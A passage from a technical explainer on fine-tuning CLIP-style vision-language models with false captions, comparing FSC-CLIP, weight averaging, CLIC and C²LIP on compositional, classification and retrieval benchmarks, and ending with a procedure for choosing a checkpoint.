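| Plain fine-tuning | 62.1% | 61.8% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| One false caption per image | 60.6% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 57.9% |

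Plain fine-tuning lowered only the ImageNet score. Adding the false caption lowered all four scores, and caption retrieval fell the most, by six points.

Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality*, blame the usual practice of applying the loss to whole-image and whole-caption embeddings. A caption and its near-miss version share most of their words, so their embeddings are nearly identical. If their cosine similarity is 0.98, the two vectors are only 0.2 apart, and their scores against any image can differ by no more than that. To widen the gap, training has to move vectors that the model also uses to distinguish objects such as dogs and buses.

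Training on false captions can also lower the scores of true ones, as it did for DAC-LLM, and this changes rankings if some captions' scores fall more than others. Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with another, and training lowers the first caption's score by 0.07 with every photograph and the second's by 0.01. The wrong caption then ranks first, 0.24 to 0.23. Searching for photographs with the first caption still gives the same ranking, because every photograph's score falls by the same amount. Zero-shot classification also chooses between texts for an image, so its accuracy should fall along with that of caption search.

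The measurements fit this explanation. Oh and colleagues found that DAC-LLM had a lower average Recall@1 than CLIP for finding captions (36.9% versus 60.0%) but a higher score for finding images (52.4% versus 45.8%), so testing only image search would have missed the decline.

### FSC-CLIP and the measured trade-off

Oh and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 on 11 compositional tests, 21 classification datasets and three retrieval datasets. They trained their own model, FSC-CLIP, on 100,000 web images with machine-written captions. For each true caption, a program made three false ones by swapping, replacing or shuffling words.

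| Model | Compositional | Classification | Finding captions | Finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 46.1 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 54.7 | 51.1 | 36.9 | 52.4 |
| NegCLIP's method, same data as FSC-CLIP | 53.5 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| FSC-CLIP | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| FSC-CLIP with LoRA | 54.2 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 54.3 |

(LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.)

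With the same data and compositional score, FSC-CLIP does 1.2 points better than NegCLIP's method on classification and 5.9 points better on caption retrieval. The trade-off remains, since its classification score is still 1.8 points below CLIP's, and the gap is 3.3 points with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

FSC-CLIP makes two changes to the usual loss. The first is an additional loss on local features, which compares individual words with parts of the image in three steps:

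1. It compares the embedding of a word with the embedding of every image patch.
2. It rescales these similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and uses them as weights to average the patches. If three patches score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the first patch makes up two thirds of the average and the second one third.
3. It compares the word with this average, and adds up the results over all the words in the caption.

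With $t_w$ for the embedding of word *w* and $\hat v_w$ for its average patch, the local similarity is

$$S_{\text{local}}(I,T)=\sum_w \exp\big(\cos(\hat v_w,t_w)/\tau\big).$$

The loss is $-\log p$, where *p* is the true caption's share of the total local similarity of the true caption and its three false versions. For the frisbee photograph, the word "white" should draw mostly on patches that show the frisbee, which gives the loss a more specific target than the whole caption. In use, the trained model still compares embeddings of whole images and whole captions, which the local loss affects only indirectly. This may be why the local loss does less damage and also brings smaller compositional gains.

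The second change softens how both the local loss and the usual loss treat false captions. Each caption's loss is multiplied by $(1-p)^2$, where *p* is now that caption's share of the weight. If the true caption already has 90% of the weight, its loss is multiplied by 0.01, and if it has 40%, by 0.36. Training therefore concentrates on the captions that the model still confuses.

The softened loss also sets a target probability of 98.5% for the true caption and 0.5% for each false one, instead of 100% and zero. At a temperature of 0.01, and ignoring the other weighting, the model reaches this target when the true caption's similarity is about 0.053 higher than each false caption's. The ordinary loss would keep widening the gap beyond that point.

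An ablation shows how much each change contributes:

| Loss on false captions | Compositional | Classification | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-caption | 54.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Local | 51.7 | 55.7 | 61.6 |
| Both | 54.4 | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| Whole-caption, softened | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Both, softened (FSC-CLIP) | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

Most of the improvement at finding captions comes from softening, which raises the whole-caption version's score by almost ten points but lowers its score on the compositional tests by 1.2. Adding the local loss to the softened version gains only another 1.1 points at finding captions and 0.7 on the compositional tests. Elsewhere, the paper lists a classification score of 55.8 instead of 55.3 for what appears to be the same softened whole-caption model, so differences of half a point mean little.

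The ablation also supports the explanation about uneven caption scores. Across the eight versions Oh and colleagues tried, the score for finding captions ranged from 46.9 to 63.2, while the score for finding images stayed between 53.7 and 55.6.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy needs no change to the training at all. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model as usual and then average its weights with those of the original. Their method is called WiSE-FT:

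$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.20 to 0.30, setting α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no longer to run.

Averaging is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a dog 2.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "cat", and the fine-tuned model scores it 1.2 and 1.5. The averages are 1.6 and 1.25, so the averaged model correctly chooses "dog". For a photograph of a brown dog, the original model gives 1.0 for "brown dog" and 1.2 for "white dog", and the fine-tuned model gives 1.9 and 1.1. The averages are 1.45 and 1.15, so the averaged model correctly chooses "brown dog". It is right both times because, on each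 picture, the gap between the two scores is larger in the model that is right than in the model that is wrong.

This equivalence fails when fine-tuning changes the whole network, and averaging two unrelated networks usually gives one that is no better than random. Averaging works here because one model started from the other, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two models' weights. On five natural distribution shifts from ImageNet, WiSE-FT beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task.

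They deliberately tested natural shifts rather than synthetic corruption. Their two closest tests to corruption measured robustness to small changes between video frames, and WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on them by 9.0 and 23.2 points. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how averaging would affect a model trained on false captions when it is given noisy photographs.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to MosaiCLIP, averaging only the image encoder and keeping the fine-tuned text encoder:

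| Model | Classification, 21 datasets | Compositional average |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 56.4 | 60.6 |
| NegCLIP | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| MosaiCLIP | 55.7 | 74.3 |
| MosaiCLIP, averaged | 56.8 | 72.9 |

Averaging recovered all the lost classification accuracy and kept about 90% of the compositional gain, but this was an easy case because the loss was small. Oh and colleagues averaged the weights of FSC-CLIP with LoRA in steps of 0.1. One mixture scored 58 on classification, slightly above CLIP, but it kept only about half of the full compositional gain, with a score of 50.

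### CLIC: false captions with little loss

CLIC, the method from Peleg and colleagues that joins two photographs and swaps words between their captions, is the best evidence that hard negatives need not do much harm. The swaps require a standard parser but no language model or image generator. Swapping words between unrelated scenes also avoids many false negatives. Exchanging "onion" and "celery" within a caption that lists salad ingredients doesn't change its meaning, but moving "onion" into the caption of a different photograph nearly always makes that caption false. A million photographs give about 500 billion possible pairs, so the same false caption rarely recurs in training.

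Peleg and colleagues also tried joining photographs that share a noun, such as two pictures of dogs. The resulting negatives were harder, as measured by the loss, but the test scores hardly changed.

CLIC retains general ability well largely because every second training step is an ordinary CLIP step on single photographs and true captions. The table shows the effect of adding the parts of the method one at a time, and the retrieval column again counts correct results in the top five.

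| Training | ImageNet | Ten other datasets | Finding COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined photographs, one true caption | 62.6% | 61.2% | 76.5% |
| Adding the false caption | 60.9% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| Adding three more true captions | 61.3% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Adding the loss for reversed sentences | 60.9% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Adding ordinary steps (CLIC) | 61.7% | 61.0% | 75.9% |

The largest loss comes from the extra *true* captions, which lower the score for finding captions by more than 12 points. Many of them describe only a detail of the photograph, whereas a COCO caption describes the whole scene. True captions, like hard negatives, can therefore damage a model. The ordinary steps recover nearly all of the lost performance, presumably because they keep training the model on the task it will be used for.

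Keeping the image encoder fixed also helped. When Peleg and colleagues trained both encoders, ImageNet accuracy was 60.5% instead of 61.7%, and the SugarCrepe++ score for replacements was 72.2% instead of 75.6%.

*No Hard Negatives Required* later reported that CLIC averaged 68.1% on 11 classification datasets, compared with 69.0% for the ViT-B/16 CLIP it started from. Applying CLIC to CLIPS, a larger CLIP-type model that was already good at retrieval, raised its score on SugarCrepe++ swaps from 60.6% to 75.1% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.4% to 77.2%.

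### C²LIP and the case against hard negatives

*No Hard Negatives Required* (March 2026) argues that researchers should stop using false captions, for three main reasons. First, models trained on false captions learn the rules that produced them, and the gains often don't carry over to other kinds of edit. Second, classification and retrieval get worse. Third, a loss on whole-caption embeddings comes too late, because the encoder has already blended "red", "couch", "tall" and "building" into one vector and lost the information about which adjective belongs to which noun.

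The paper's own model, C²LIP, uses only true text. A parser extracts noun phrases such as "a red couch" from ordinary captions. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so a short phrase is harder to match by individual words than a long caption is. Two extra losses use these phrases:

- **Phrase to image.** The model learns to match the embedding of the whole image to all the phrases in its caption, and to reject phrases from other captions.
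- **Phrase to region.** The phrase's embedding determines how much weight each image patch gets. The model then learns to match the phrase to the weighted average of the patches, which should mostly show the couch.

C²LIP uses both losses only during training, so it takes no longer to run than the original. The phrase-to-image loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on SugarCrepe. Plain fine-tuning averaged 81.7%, adding this loss raised the average to 85.3%, and adding the phrase-to-region loss raised it to 85.6%. That last gain is small, so it only weakly supports the claim that blending within the encoder is a root cause of the problem.

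C²LIP has the highest overall average among models of its size in the paper's comparison, which covers SugarCrepe, SugarCrepe++, ImageNet and four retrieval datasets. But it starts from SigLIP, which is a stronger model than the CLIP versions behind most of its rivals. Comparing each model with its own starting point gives a different impression:

| Model | Overall average before | Overall average after | Gain | Change on 11 classification datasets |
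|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | 62.8 | 67.7 | 4.9 | −6.7 |
| CLIC | 63.5 | 68.2 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| SigLIP, plain fine-tuning | 70.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| C²LIP | 70.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | −2.3 |

The three specialized methods gain almost the same amount. A five-point gain is probably harder from 70.0 than from 62.8, and NegCLIP was trained on COCO, the source of several of the tests. Still, C²LIP's lead over CLIC comes almost entirely from the starting model.

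The classification results are the best evidence against the case against hard negatives, because CLIC uses them and loses less accuracy than C²LIP does. The paper gives C²LIP's loss as 2.9%, which is relative to SigLIP's score; accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.7%. Nearly half of that fall comes from one dataset of aircraft models, where accuracy dropped from 43.8% to 32.8%. The paper attributes the fall on ImageNet partly to less diverse training data, but plain fine-tuning on the same data only lowered SigLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.9%, so most of the fall must come from the new loss functions. The paper's other explanation is more plausible. Training on every phrase in a caption teaches the model to represent the whole scene, while a model does better on ImageNet if it concentrates on the main object.

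Results on rewording are mixed. On SugarCrepe++, CLIC beat C²LIP by 3.8 points on swaps, although CLIC started out weaker, and trailed it by 3.1 points on replacements. When the test used only the text encoder, C²LIP scored 75.3% on replacements, compared with 58.1% for CLIC.

*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) provides further evidence that hard negatives can work alongside better training on true captions. Its model, READ-CLIP, keeps the hard negatives and adds two training tasks for the text encoder. In one, the encoder learns to place a caption near its paraphrase. In the other, it learns to embed a caption so that a frozen language model can use the embedding to write a different caption of the same picture. READ-CLIP scored 69.8% on the SugarCrepe++ task that includes images, compared with 65.0%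 for NegCLIP and 60.0% for CLIP.

So false captions aren't necessary for compositional gains, and they don't have to cause large losses. It is less clear whether they still help once a model has varied true captions. In CLIC's ablation, adding the false caption raised the SugarCrepe++ score on swaps from 49.3% to 53.7% and lowered the score on replacements from 69.8% to 68.7%, but this was before the extra true captions were added. The ablation doesn't include the most useful comparison, which would be the complete method without the false caption.

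### Choosing a checkpoint

Later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) often score higher on compositional tests and lower on classification. When Peleg and colleagues trained CLIC on COCO for five passes instead of two, the SugarCrepe++ score on replacements rose from 73.0% to 73.5% and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.7%. Wortsman and colleagues warn that accuracy on the task a model was trained for can't be used to identify the settings that will be most robust elsewhere. FSC-CLIP, CLIC and C²LIP were also tested on undamaged inputs, so robustness to corruption has to be measured separately.

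When the scores disagree, the following procedure gives a defensible choice:

1. **Set limits before training.** Decide how much clean classification, retrieval and corrupted accuracy the application can afford to lose.
2. **Collect candidates.** Save several checkpoints, and average each promising one with the original at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Include the untouched model and one with plain fine-tuning.
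3. **Test them all with the same software.** Published scores aren't a safe substitute. NegCLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 60.9% according to Peleg and colleagues and 55.7% according to *No Hard Negatives Required*, although both give 63.3% for the original CLIP. The compositional test should include rewordings, and retrieval needs testing in both directions.
4. **Test corruption by type.** Damage images and captions separately. If training changed only the text encoder, the embeddings of the damaged photographs are the same for every candidate and need computing only once.
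5. **Discard candidates that break a limit**, then choose the one with the best score on the main task. If two are within the margin of error, take the one closer to the original. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points.
6. **Confirm the choice on fresh data**, because the best of 20 candidates will look slightly better than it is.

Suppose the limits are a loss of one point on clean images and one on corrupted images, and the candidates score as follows:

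| Candidate | Compositional | Clean classification | Corrupted classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58% | 63% | 40% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60% | 62% | 40% |
| Hard negatives, halfway | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Hard negatives, final | 68% | 59% | 37% |
| Final, averaged at α = 0.5 | 66% | 62% | 40% |

The halfway and final checkpoints lose too much on clean images, and the averaged model has the best compositional score of the rest. Someone who only needs to pick between similar captions of sharp photographs could drop the limits and take the final checkpoint. Neither choice improves robustness to corruption, since no candidate beats the untouched model's 40%. If accuracy on corrupted images matters most, it would be better to train again with positive augmentation.
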